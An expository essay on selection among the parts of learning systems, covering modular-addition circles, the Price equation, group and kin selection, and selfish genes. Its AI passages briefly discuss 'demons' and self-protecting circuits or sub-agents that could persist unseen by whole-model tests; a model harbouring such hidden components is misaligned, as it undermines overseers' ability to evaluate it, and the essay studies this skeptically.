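# Selection among the parts of a learning system, and what tests of the whole model miss

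## What selection among parts means

Selection among parts is the idea that training a machine-learning model strengthens some of its components and lets others weaken, for reasons that may not match what the developers want from the whole model. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where natural selection can act on genes, cells, organisms and groups, and can favor different traits at each level. It matters for AI because developers mostly judge a model by its outputs, and training can leave different components in two models that produce the same outputs.

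In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to add on a clock with 59 hours, where 57 plus 5 makes 3. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, which start out random and change during training. A network can solve the clock problem by arranging the 59 numbers around a circle, so that adding a number becomes a rotation. Any of 29 circles works, because neighbours on the circle can differ by 1, by 2, and so on up to 29. The circle of frequency k puts the number t at the point (cos(2πkt/59), sin(2πkt/59)). The random starting weights contain a faint version of every circle. After training, three to five circles remain and the others have shrunk almost to nothing.

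A circle that grew and a circle that faded both fit the training data. Multiplying every number by a suitable constant, and going round the clock as needed, turns one circle into the other and keeps every sum correct. Nothing in the task favours either circle, so a test of the finished network's answers should give the same score whichever one survives. This follows from the symmetry of the problem; Ding and colleagues did not measure it directly. They measured which circles survived, and found that initial strength mattered a lot. Across 10 random starting points with 50 training runs each, the correlation between a circle's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. A circle survived in nearly every run when the researchers made it much larger than the rest before training, and rarely survived when they made it much smaller.

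The circles cooperate as well as compete. A trained network fails at the task when only one circle is kept, still makes large errors with two, and has almost no error with three. From a given starting point, some circles also work better than others. A network that began with only the two circles that had come out strongest in an earlier run learned the task well using just those two, while a network that began with two circles picked at random struggled and ended up with at least three.

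### The terms

Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a number that rises as the network's outputs get worse, and gradient descent lowers it by repeatedly moving every weight a small step in the direction that most reduces it. For a weight w, a loss L and a step size η, the rule is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Ding and colleagues used a strong decay. At their settings, the usual form of the rule removes half a percent of each weight per step, so a weight that the loss did nothing to support would halve in about 140 steps. This decay made the circles rivals. The pull of the loss on the circles peaked around step 100 and had almost gone by step 1,000, after which decay caused most of the change in them. Without decay, every circle survived and the network failed to generalise to sums outside its training data.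 "Rival" and "compete" do not imply intention here.

A part is any sub-unit of a learning system that can gain or lose influence. A circuit is a subnetwork that carries out an identifiable computation. A module is a part with a clearer boundary, which comes from the design or from sparse connections. The standard example is an expert, one of the many sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to only a few of them. A sub-agent is a part that acts as if it pursued an objective of its own. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one moment of training. Although it holds a whole model, it is also a part of any development process that saves many checkpoints and releases one.

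Whole-model evaluation means judging a model only by its outputs, using measures such as its loss, its benchmark scores or its behaviour in safety tests. An evaluator could grade every sum in the clock problem this way without learning which circles produced the answers.

### Which parts meet the conditions for selection

A level of selection is the scale at which differences in success change what persists. In biology it can be the gene, the organism or the group, and in machine learning it can be the circuit, the model or a population of models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) recounts how biologists in the 1960s disputed whether selection can favour traits that help a group but harm its members, and how Richard Dawkins shifted attention to genes in the 1970s. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend,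 later discussed "demons" (patterns that exploit a flawed search process to perpetuate themselves), circuits that might behave like selfish genes, and sub-agents. Kidd's *Selection processes for subagents* sketches how sub-agents might arise.

The usual test for whether selection can operate comes from *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), which reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals must differ (variation), those differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differences in success), and offspring must resemble their parents in that success (inheritance). Lewontin stressed that these conditions require neither a particular mechanism of inheritance nor scarce resources. If two bacterial strains grow in unlimited broth, the one that divides faster still takes a growing share. The conditions therefore apply to genes, populations and species as well as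 organisms. He also complained that biologists had plenty of theory but almost no direct evidence of selection on these other units, which is a reason for caution when applying the argument to neural networks.

Checkpoints easily meet the conditions for selection, because they vary, developers keep the better ones, and a copied file inherits everything in the original. Some training methods rely on this. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes populations of agents in which each agent improves by gradient descent for a while, and then a clone of a strong agent replaces a weak one. On a larger scale, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likens gradient descent on one model to the development of a single organism, and likens evolution to the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use,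 ban or copy. What spreads depends on the criteria behind those choices, and *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) concludes that the selecting environment is part of the alignment problem.

Modules partly meet the conditions for selection. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model start out different and receive different shares of the inputs, so they vary and differ in success. Ordinary training does not copy experts, though an engineer can. Whatever holds for circuits or modules also holds for the sub-agents they compose, but someone must first show that a network contains sub-agents.

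Inheritance is what makes selection hard to apply to circuits. The 29 circles varied and had different outcomes, but none reproduced. A circle at step 1,001 resembles the one at step 1,000 because it is the same circle, slightly changed, so "inheritance" here can only mean persistence from one training step to the next.

Several papers apply the Darwinian vocabulary anyway. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) interprets the training of a network with more weights than it needs as selection over many random initial variants. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) calls training "Darwinian selection where fitness equals spectral gap", though it labels its survival criterion a heuristic. The spectral gap measures how clearly one direction of change in the weights stands apart from the next. In *Pruning as Evolution* (2026), a method for thinning out networks, each group of weights has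 a "population mass" that grows or shrinks depending on how its fitness compares with the average. Redundant groups then crowd each other out, and some decay even though they contribute something. That result follows from growth equations chosen for the method, so it illustrates the weak form of the idea but doesn't show that ordinary training works this way.

Neuroscientists had the same argument about brains. Gerald Edelman's "neural Darwinism" proposed that groups of neurons compete during development and that the successful ones remain. Francis Crick objected that the theory had no equivalent of a replicator. *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* defends Edelman on the grounds that his theory needs only a repertoire to select from, but concedes that this means the theory is not evolutionary. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* adds that neural Darwinism describes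 one round of variation and selection, while evolution needs many. Under the strict definition in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, a unit of selection must replicate and have hereditary variation, so a circuit does not qualify.

The biologist Ford Doolittle has argued for a looser standard, under which selection can act on things that never reproduce and merely last for different lengths of time. Peter Godfrey-Smith considers selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process", a view that *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* quotes and disputes. The disagreement is about what persistence alone can produce. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* points out that without copying and mutation, selection may do no more than sort the variants present at the start, and their variety can only shrink. Such sorting explains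 why durable things are still around but, as *The evolution of Gaia(s)* stresses, not why anything would tend to become more durable. *From episodes to populations* describes how persistence can get past that limit and play the role of fitness without replication, if new patterns keep forming and the surviving ones influence what forms next.

Neural networks fall between these positions, because training can create new variants as well as sort existing ones. The drop from 29 circles to a handful looks like sorting, but when Ding and colleagues erased every circle but one before training, the network regrew others and finished with four. Training creates new variants by following the gradient of the loss, whereas biological mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs. That difference matters for how far a part could drift from the purpose of the whole.

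### When selection among parts would be a problem

Selection among circuits could be real and still give nobody a reason to worry. The worry depends on three things being true together:

1. Parts differ in how well they persist.
2. What makes a part persist differs from what the whole is trained for.
3. The difference does not show in tests of the whole.

The circles clearly meet the first requirement but only partly meet the second. A circle's initial strength comes from the random start and is unrelated to clock arithmetic, but the strongest circles also let the network learn the task sooner, so what helped a circle persist overlapped with what helped reduce the loss. The circles meet the third requirement, but harmlessly, because a 59-hour clock allows only 3,481 possible questions, and a network that answers all of them correctly has no other situation in which its choice of circle could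 cause an error.

Larger models lack that protection, because no test can cover every input they will receive. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) uses the biologists' term "neutral" for alternatives that perform about equally well now but differ in how well they suit future conditions. A test that covers only present conditions cannot distinguish between such alternatives, so whatever favoured one over another during training can affect the model's behaviour later.

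The requirements can fail separately. If parts persist only because they are useful to the whole, the second fails, and "selection" just means successful training. The third can fail while the first two hold, as in a red mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* that Lewontin described. Abnormal particles inside the cell displace the normal ones, even though moulds left with only the abnormal kind die. Selection among the particles opposes selection among the moulds, but a dead mould is easy to notice. A circuit that did comparable damage to a model would raise the loss, and gradient descent would tend to weaken the circuit.

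### The weak claim and the strong claim

"Selection among parts" can mean either a weak claim or a much stronger one. The weak claim is that parts compete during training, and that the training loss alone does not determine which of them wins. The strong claim is that parts acquire traits that help them persist at the expense of the whole system's objective.

Evidence for the weak claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the strong one, and biologists have made this error too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common mistake in reading work on levels of selection is to assume that anything selection acts on must also have adaptations at that level. The encyclopedia contrasts peppered moths with Darwin's finches. Dark moths already existed, and only their share of the population grew as industry changed their surroundings. The finches' beaks changed over many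 rounds of selection, until their shapes were outside the range found in the ancestral birds and suited particular foods.

The surviving circles resemble the moths. They were there at the start and grew, and nothing in the experiments suggests that any circle developed a feature that protected it. The strong claim needs something closer to the beaks: a feature that appeared during training, stayed because it helped the part that carried it persist, and harmed the whole. The feature's history matters as much as the feature itself, since a circuit might last only by being in a region of the network that gradient updates barely change, which would be luck. Biologists similarly distinguish a fortuitous benefit to a group from a trait that evolved because it benefited the group.

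The weak claim requires only variation and unequal persistence, and circuits have both. The doubt about inheritance matters for the strong claim, which requires new variants over many rounds and some way of retaining the ones that last. Copying can provide that for checkpoints, at least where developers keep training and selecting the copies. Inside a single network, new variants come from gradient descent, which pushes each change toward lower loss. A self-protecting circuit would therefore have to arise from changes that harm the network as a whole in ways the gradient doesn't reflect.

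## Counting selection at two levels with the Price equation

Finding out whether parts gain at the expense of a whole requires counting changes at both levels. Biologists do this with the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into the amount due to selection and the amount due to everything else. George Price, a chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published it in 1970 and extended it two years later. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from little more than the definitions of a share and an average.

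### Deriving the equation

Suppose parent i makes up a share qᵢ of a population, has a trait of size zᵢ and leaves wᵢ offspring, whose average trait is zᵢ + Δzᵢ. Here w stands for fitness, not for a weight in a network. A bar marks an average over all parents, so w̄ is mean fitness and z̄ is the average trait. The offspring of parent i make up a share qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the next generation, which gives a new average of

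z̄′ = Σ qᵢ (wᵢ/w̄)(zᵢ + Δzᵢ)

Multiplying by w̄ and subtracting w̄z̄ from both sides leaves

w̄ Δz̄ = [Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄] + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The bracket holds the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance. With E for an average over parents, the result is the Price equation:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term, transmission, accounts for differences between parents and their offspring and is zero if offspring copy their parents exactly.

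The Price equation doesn't depend on biology and can compare any two collections, as long as each member of the second matches one member of the first. It also doesn't assume a straight-line relation between trait and fitness, and Gardner corrects other biologists on this point. But Price showed that the covariance between trait and fitness equals the slope of the best-fitting line multiplied by the variance of the trait. The slope corresponds to Lewontin's condition of differences in success, and the variance to his condition of variation.

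For the two-level form, let the "parents" be groups. Write W for a group's average fitness and Z for its average trait, and weight each group by its size:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(W ΔZ)

In the two-level Price equation, mean fitness times the change in the average trait equals the covariance between group fitness and group trait, plus the average across groups of each group's fitness times the change in its trait. *The Price Equation Program* (2018) uses this form with the share of one type of individual in each group as the trait.

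For each group, W ΔZ has the same form as the left side of the original equation, so the equation applies again inside the group. If offspring copy their parents, W ΔZ is the covariance of fitness and trait among the members. What counts as transmission at the group level can therefore be selection among individuals. The same substitution works for parts within individuals, and at each lower level.

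### Cooperators who lose everywhere and gain overall

One group of 100 has 80 cooperators and another has 20, and the rest of each group are defectors. A cooperator leaves 1 + 5p offspring, where p is its group's share of cooperators, and a defector in the same group leaves 0.5 more. Both types leave more offspring in the group with more cooperators, but within each group defectors leave more than cooperators.

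In the first group, 80 cooperators leave 5 offspring each and 20 defectors leave 5.5. That makes 400 cooperators and 110 defectors, so the cooperators' share falls from 80% to 78.4%. The second group ends with 40 cooperators and 200 defectors, so the cooperators' share there falls from 20% to 16.7%. Yet across both groups their share rises from 50% to 58.7%, or 440 of 750 individuals, because the group with most of the cooperators grows to 510 while the other reaches only 240.

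The Price equation quantifies the two effects. The groups' fitnesses are 5.1 and 2.4, and their covariance with the groups' shares of cooperators is 0.405. Within each group, the covariance is minus the defector's bonus times p(1 − p), where p is the group's share of cooperators. This equals −0.08 in both groups. The sum of the between-group and within-group terms is 0.325, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 3.75 gives the rise of 8.7 percentage points.

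Now raise the defector's bonus to 1.8.

| | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators in the first group | 80% → 78.4% | 80% → 74.6% |
| Cooperators in the second group | 20% → 16.7% | 20% → 11.6% |
| Cooperators overall | 50% → 58.7% | 50% → 50% |
| Mean fitness | 3.75 | 4.40 |
| Between-group term | +0.405 | +0.288 |
| Within-group term | −0.080 | −0.288 |

With the larger bonus, the terms cancel exactly. An observer who tracked only the overall share would see no change, even though selection is acting at both levels and is stronger within groups than before.

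The average can stay misleading for some time. If the groups remain closed and keep breeding under the same rule, cooperators' overall share is 50.5% after the second generation and 49.2% after the third, when they make up 60% of the first group and 2.5% of the second. Their overall share drops to 45% in the fourth generation and keeps falling. Defectors out-reproduce cooperators inside any closed group, so cooperators would eventually dwindle even with the smaller bonus. They last only if something keeps re-creating the differences between groups.

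Without those initial differences, the between-group term would be zero. If both groups began with 50 cooperators, a bonus of 0.5 would cut the overall share to 46.7% in one generation. For an extreme kind of cooperator, *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) calculated that the gain between groups outweighed the loss within them only while groups averaged fewer than about 1.5 members, so that most groups held a single type.

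### Groups as environments and groups that reproduce

In this example, a group's fitness is the average number of offspring its members leave, and no group founds another. *Multi-Level Selection in Biology* (Ellis, 2013) builds on a distinction from the philosopher Samir Okasha's *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), the frequency of a trait among individuals changes, and groups matter as the environments those individuals live in. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), the frequency of different kinds of group changes, so groups themselves must reproduce, split or die out at different rates.

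Counting groups instead of individuals can reverse the answer. With the smaller bonus, cooperators rise to 58.7% of all individuals. But there are two groups before and two after, and the average group's share of cooperators falls from 50% to 47.5%. Selection therefore favours cooperation under MLS1, while under MLS2 there is no selection between groups, only a decline in cooperation within the average group.

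In machine learning, a checkpoint that developers copy is a candidate for MLS2. A module that nobody copies, but that affects how useful its circuits are, could at most be an environment in the MLS1 sense.

Biologists disagree about whether MLS1 and MLS2 are always separate processes. Martins and Nomura (2026) note these doubts in *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies of group and multilevel selection models. The example gives the doubts some support. If the groups split as they grew, and the first left on average 5.1 daughter groups like itself for every 2.4 from the second, the average group would hold 58.7% cooperators, the same percentage as among individuals.

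### Group selection or kin selection

Biologists have argued for decades over whether group selection is needed to explain this kind of cooperation. The rival explanation is kin selection, in which altruism can spread if the help goes to relatives, who tend to carry the same genes. Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, altruism spreads when br > c, where b is the fitness the recipients gain, r is their relatedness to the helper, and c is the fitness the helper loses.

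Gardner derives this rule from the same covariance that yields the group terms, but he divides it with a multiple regression rather than between and within groups. The regression estimates the effect of one variable while holding the others fixed. One part is the effect of an individual's own trait on its fitness, and the other is the effect of its social partners' traits. Relatedness becomes a measure of how far an individual's trait predicts its partners' traits. It can be negative, which made a theory of spite possible.

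In the two-group example, the cost c is the bonus a cooperator forgoes, and b is 5. The average cooperator lives in a group that is 68% cooperators and the average defector in one that is 32%, so r is the difference, 0.36, even if no one in the example shares an ancestor. The product of b and r is 1.8, so cooperators gain overall if the bonus is below 1.8 and lose if it is above, the same balance point the group terms gave. For the smaller bonus, the group account gives a total of 0.405 − 0.080 and the kin account gives 0.450 − 0.125, both equal to 0.325.

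That agreement is the best argument for treating the two as one process. Gardner shows that it holds for any population, because both methods start from the same covariance and differ only in how they divide it. He concludes that the long debate was "largely over nothing". *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (2016) reports that most biologists accept the formal equivalence, though dissent has grown. It also points out that both accounts require cooperators to meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance.

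The best counterargument is that two accounts can agree on a total but disagree about what caused it. In Ellis's example, a herd of fast buffalo survives better than a herd of slow ones, but speed would help each animal just as much if it lived alone. A defensive ring against lions, however, helps only because there is a herd.

The Price equation doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose fast animals leave two offspring and slow ones leave one, and one herd of 100 has 80 fast animals while another has 20. The covariance between being fast and number of offspring is 0.25 in total, and 0.09 of that is between herds. More than a third of the selection therefore counts as "between groups", even though an animal's herd has no effect on how many offspring it leaves.

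Contextual analysis is the rival method designed to avoid this. It fits the equation

w = β₁z + β₂Z + e

where z is the individual's trait, Z is the group's average and e is the part of fitness that neither explains. Group selection exists only if β₂ differs from zero, meaning that the group's make-up affects fitness beyond the individual's own trait. For the running animals β₂ is zero. For the cooperators it is 5, whatever the defector's bonus. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* (2011) chose this method over the Price equation for that reason, and tested whether the average aggression in a male's pool helped explain his fitness once his own aggression was taken into account.

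Contextual analysis makes the opposite mistake in other cases. Suppose every group has food for the same number of offspring, and stronger members take a larger share. A strong individual then does worse among other strong individuals, so β₂ is not zero, even though no group produces more offspring than another. This case fits Gardner's objection that the method doesn't measure group selection in the traditional sense, because it treats individuals as the things selected and their fitness as what matters.

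Martins and Nomura found that few studies take either extreme position. Of the 68 in their review that discussed equivalence, 12 affirmed it without qualification, 3 rejected it, 39 held that it depends on the case, and 14 accepted that the mathematics is equivalent but not the explanations. One author did all the coding, and the sample consists of papers about models, so these figures are a guide to that literature and not to the views of biologists in general. In the cooperator example, we know the cause from the fitness rule, which states that each individual does better in a more cooperative group, and not from any of the three ways of dividing the result.

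### Carrying the mathematics over to learning

Steven Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* applies the equation to parameters instead of biological traits. The selection term is a slope times a variance, so Frank rewrites it as a push toward better performance, scaled by how much room there is to move. With transmission and random noise added, the change in a set of parameters θ is

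Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric M sets how far a given force moves the parameters in each direction. The bias b covers changes from other sources, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. In a biological population, M comes from the existing variation. In plain gradient descent, M is the step size, which an engineer picks.

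Frank claims that natural selection, Bayesian updating, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms are special cases of this formula. He presents it as a common mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis.

The crucial step is going from a population to a single network. As the variants in a population cluster around one value, the slope across the population becomes the gradient at that value. Once M, f, b and ξ are known, the variants' frequencies have no further effect on the update, so the formula also applies to a system with no variants. Writing gradient descent this way is legitimate, but it doesn't show that anything inside the network competes.

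The two-level version is closer to real selection because it covers algorithms with a fast inner loop and a slow outer one. Frank distinguishes these algorithms by what the inner loop passes on. In a simplified version of a model by Hinton and Nowlan, individuals inherit a string of 20 bits and succeed only if they find one target string, which a random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching. Each individual tries random changes during its life but passes on the original string. Learning still speeds up evolution, because individuals that start closer to the target are more likely to reach it.

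Other algorithms pass on what the inner loop learned. The look-ahead optimizer takes several ordinary training steps, then moves its stored weights part of the way toward the resulting weights. Frank compares the inner steps to selection within groups and the outer update to selection between them. His comparison is about successive versions of a whole network, so it is more relevant to checkpoints than to circuits.

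Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, work in the opposite direction, using learning theory to explain biology. They treat the loss function as the counterpart of fitness and propose seven principles of evolution. The first is that every evolving system has a loss function that evolution minimises. Under the next three, variables change at different speeds, wide gaps between those speeds separate the variables into distinct levels, and the slower variables are enough to describe the faster ones statistically. Under the last three, a system can take in useful variables and exclude harmful ones, replication and elimination can occur at every level, and slow levels absorb information from fast ones and pass it back down for prediction. On this view, genes are slow variables that acquired the ability to replicate, and natural selection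 follows from learning.

Conflict between levels is also central to the theory of Vanchurin and colleagues. Selection on cells favours rapid division, while selection on organisms favours controlled division. They argue that whenever a new level of organisation evolves, selection at that higher level comes to dominate, but only through elaborate and error-prone mechanisms that restrain the lower level.

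The analogy with AI training is weaker here than it looks. Vanchurin and colleagues assume that survival amounts to solving an optimisation problem, and a cell and an organism can have different problems to solve. In ordinary training, one loss function supplies the gradient for every weight, so a conflict between levels would need another source. The theory's general principles don't establish that a network contains one.

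### Why the equation can't explain a change

The Price equation is true by definition, so no observation could contradict it. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's statement that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs to be told exactly that. In his view, the equation defines selection, and predicting what selection will do requires a model with further assumptions. In the cooperator example, those assumptions were the offspring numbers.

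Even the division into two terms depends on whether each group's growth is weighted by its old or new share of cooperators. With the smaller bonus, weighting by the old shares gives a between-group term that adds 10.8 percentage points to the cooperators' overall share and a within-group term that removes 2.1. Weighting by the new shares gives 11.1 and 2.5, with the same total apart from rounding.

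Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces this to the product rule of calculus, which splits a change in a product by holding one factor fixed while the other varies. Backpropagation, which calculates the gradient for every weight in a network, uses the same mathematics for credit assignment, the problem of dividing the success or failure of the whole among its parts. Frank argues that such a division has no causal meaning until someone specifies a "what if" comparison, including what stays fixed. Economists use an identical formula to study pay gaps, but they often care most about the term a biologist would treat as a remainder.

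Another complication is that luck can inflate the covariance, so a trait may appear to be under selection merely because its carriers were fortunate (*Natural Selection beyond Life?*, 2021). Gardner addresses this by defining fitness as an expected number of offspring, but that requires knowing the probabilities of the possible outcomes as well as the outcome that occurred.

The hardest part of applying the Price equation to a neural network is deciding, before any calculation, which weights belong to which circuit and how to measure a circuit's influence before and after training. The results can't show whether those decisions were sound, because the equation would produce a between-group term and a within-group term even if the researcher had assigned the weights to circuits at random.

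## How parts of organisms gain at the organism's expense

Genes are much easier to track than circuits, because biologists can follow a known stretch of DNA from parent to offspring and know what share of offspring would inherit it if inheritance were fair. Most animals and plants have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, puts one of the two copies into each egg or sperm, and each copy normally has a 50% chance of being included. With equal odds, a gene variant can't gain an advantage over the other variant inside the organism, so apart from luck it spreads only by helping its carriers survive and reproduce.

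In meiotic drive, a gene variant reaches more than half of a carrier's offspring instead of the usual half. Such a variant, called a driver, can spread even if it causes its carriers to have fewer offspring. Biologists call drivers and other genes that spread at the organism's expense "selfish".

### Poison, antidote and the mouse t haplotype

The best-known driver is the t haplotype of the house mouse. A haplotype is a set of gene variants that offspring inherit together, and this one takes up about a third of chromosome 17. A male with one t chromosome and one normal chromosome makes equal numbers of both kinds of sperm. In *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (2026), Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues trace the advantage of the t sperm to events during their development:

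1. Several genes on the t haplotype disrupt a protein that controls the beating of the sperm's tail. They act before the sperm separate, so they affect both kinds.
2. Another gene on the t haplotype makes an altered version of that protein, which partly restores the tail's function.
3. The altered version appears late and stays in the cell that made it, so it protects only t sperm.

The normal sperm move vigorously but get nowhere, as *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* describes, so t sperm fertilise most of the eggs. Biologists call this a poison-antidote system, although the mouse version disables rival sperm rather than killing them. In *Podospora* fungi, the poison spreads to all the developing spores, but the antidote stays in those that carry the driver, so the others die.

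Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, measured inheritance of the t haplotype and its effect on litter size in descendants of wild Swiss mice. When carrier males mated with normal females, 89.7% of 175 pups inherited the t haplotype. When carrier females mated with normal males, 51.8% of 203 pups did, which is consistent with fair inheritance. Litters from two carriers were about 40% smaller, roughly four pups instead of seven, because embryos with two copies of this t haplotype die before birth. Litters with only one carrier parent showed no such loss. The t haplotype therefore does little harm to litter size while it is rare, because carriers seldom mate with each other.

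These rates allow a rough calculation of how far the t haplotype could spread. Suppose that mice mate at random, that mothers pass it on fairly, and that the death of embryos with two copies is the only cost. If k is the share of a carrier father's offspring that inherit it, the share of adults that are carriers settles at

H = 1 − √(1/k − 1)

With fair inheritance, k is 0.5 and H is zero, so the t haplotype dies out. When k is 0.9, the number of carriers at first grows by 40% per generation, because fathers pass the t haplotype to 90% of their offspring and mothers to 50%. Growth stops when two-thirds of adults are carriers. At that point, a fifth of embryos die each generation.

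Most wild populations have fewer carriers than this, between none and about 30% according to Presgraves and colleagues, so carriers must have disadvantages that the calculation leaves out. For example, *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice* reports that when a female mates with several males, carrier males father very few pups in competition with normal males, which suggests that the antidote leaves t sperm partly impaired. The barn population behind the Swiss experiment came closer to the calculated level, with carriers averaging 55% of the adult males in 2004 and 65% in 2005.

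The t haplotype outcompetes the alternative version inside each carrier male, but selection among embryos and among males works against it. These two levels of selection have opposed each other for more than a million years, and neither has prevailed.

Drive can also occur without a poison. When a plant or animal makes an egg, meiosis produces four cells and only one becomes the egg, so a chromosome gains by ending up in that cell. A maize chromosome called *Ab10* has large blocks of repeated DNA that motor proteins pull quickly towards the end of the dividing cell where the egg will form. It reaches 70% to 83% of a carrier's offspring. Plants with two copies make less seed and poorer pollen, and only about 6% of maize lines carry it.

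### Jumping genes, mitochondria and cancer cells

Transposable elements, or jumping genes, gain by inserting copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. This harms the organism when a copy lands inside a gene it needs or when the process breaks chromosomes. Transposable elements are the largest component of many genomes, but cells silence many of them, and copies that land in unused DNA do little harm. Presgraves and colleagues note that some have taken on essential functions.

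Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have their own DNA, and in many plants they reach the next generation only through seeds. According to *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities in Plant Speciation*, a mitochondrial gene that stops a plant making pollen will therefore spread if the energy saved goes into extra seeds, even though the plant loses the offspring it would have fathered. Genes in the cell's nucleus are passed on through both pollen and seeds, so selection favours nuclear "restorer" genes that restore pollen production. Some populations contain a mixture of female plants and plants with both sexes. In others, both the sterilising gene and its restorer have spread to every plant, and all of them make pollen normally.

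Cancer is selection among the cells of one body. A cell with mutations that free it from the limits on division leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and further mutations that help it obtain nutrients or escape the immune system spread in the same way. The resulting tumour destroys tissue, impairs function and often kills the body. Except in a few rare transmissible cancers, the cell lineage dies with the body, so tumours in the next generation have to evolve anew. Selection among organisms can improve the defences against cancer only to the extent that cancer reduces the number of offspring, which is one reason most cancers appear in old age.

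### Muir's hens

Animal breeders can select individuals or whole groups. They usually breed from the best individuals, but hens in a shared cage affect each other, and some injure their cage-mates by pecking. The geneticist William Muir therefore selected whole cages. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* reports that each cage held nine hens with the same father, and that Muir kept or rejected the whole family based on the cage's survival and egg production. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, which was similar to the mortality of unselected hens kept in individual cages.

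The problem with choosing individuals is that a hen's own record leaves out what she does to the others. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* separates a gene's direct effect, on the animal that carries it, from its associative effect, on the animals around it. In a cage of n birds, the full effect of one bird's genes is

total effect = direct effect + (n − 1) × associative effect

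Suppose a hen's aggression lets her lay 20 extra eggs but makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 5 fewer. She has the best record in the cage, but the cage as a whole produces 20 fewer eggs. If a breeder keeps selecting the top layer until all nine birds are aggressive, each hen gains 20 eggs from her own aggression and loses 40 to her cage-mates', so she lays 20 fewer than a hen in a peaceful cage.

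Muir's experiment doesn't test this directly, because he compared his birds with unselected hens rather than with a line bred from the best individuals. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* recounts a closer test in Japanese quail. Researchers limited the birds' access to food and bred two lines for weight at six weeks. They selected one line only on the direct effects of a bird's genes, and the other on both those and the effects on cage-mates. Over 23 rounds of selection, the line selected on both effects gained about half a gram per round. The line selected only on direct effects gained nothing, and its deaths rose by about a third of a bird per round. The margins of error are roughly half of each estimate, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

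Because Muir's cages held families, selecting a cage also meant selecting a set of relatives, so his result fits kin selection as well as group selection. But group selection can also work without close kinship. The geneticist Michael Wade formed groups of flour beetles at random and selected for larger or smaller populations. Selecting groups changed population size in both directions, whereas selecting individuals had no effect.

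*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* says that group selection works best when groups are small, consist of close relatives, exchange few migrants, and die out completely when they fail. A breeder can impose these conditions, but most biologists think they occur together too rarely in the wild to explain much cooperation there.

### How organisms keep their parts in line

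An organism meets those conditions far better than most groups of animals do, because of how it develops and reproduces. Policing means any mechanism that stops parts from gaining at the expense of the whole. Fair meiosis is the most basic example, because it keeps the within-organism selection term in the Price equation at zero.

The single-cell bottleneck has a similar effect on cells. Most animals and plants begin as one fertilised egg, so their cells start out genetically almost identical, which leaves little variation for selection among them to act on. Mutations create differences later, but each new body starts again from one cell. If that cell carries a harmful mutation, every cell of the new organism inherits it, and selection among organisms can remove it. The bottleneck is less effective against mitochondria, because an egg contains many of them.

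Recombination is the exchange of matching segments between paired chromosomes before they go into eggs or sperm. *Hybrid Sterility, Genetic Conflict and Complex Speciation* explains why this hinders drivers that need two genes, one to attack and one to protect. If recombination separates the two genes, the attacking gene can end up on a chromosome that is vulnerable to the attack. That chromosome, which biologists call a suicide combination, destroys itself.

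Another, broader argument is that recombination keeps genes aligned with the organism because it changes each gene's partners unpredictably from one generation to the next. A variant that gained only alongside certain others would soon be separated from them, while one that helps build a healthy organism does well with almost any partners. Because each variant appears with many different sets of partners, selection also depends more on the variant's own effects. Neural-network training has no close equivalent, though dropout, which switches off random units during training, is somewhat similar.

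The t haplotype is good evidence for this argument. It contains inversions, stretches of chromosome that have flipped round and no longer recombine with the normal version, so its genes are inherited together. Drivers in maize, fruit flies and the fungus *Neurospora* have inversions too. But without recombination, selection is worse at removing harmful mutations, and these drivers have accumulated many of them.

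But some drivers don't need partner genes that recombination could separate them from. In fission yeast, a single gene of the *wtf* family can make both the poison and the antidote, and Presgraves and colleagues report that the family has existed for more than 100 million years. Transposable elements also spread without a fixed set of partners. The argument therefore applies much better to alliances of genes than to genes that can drive alone.

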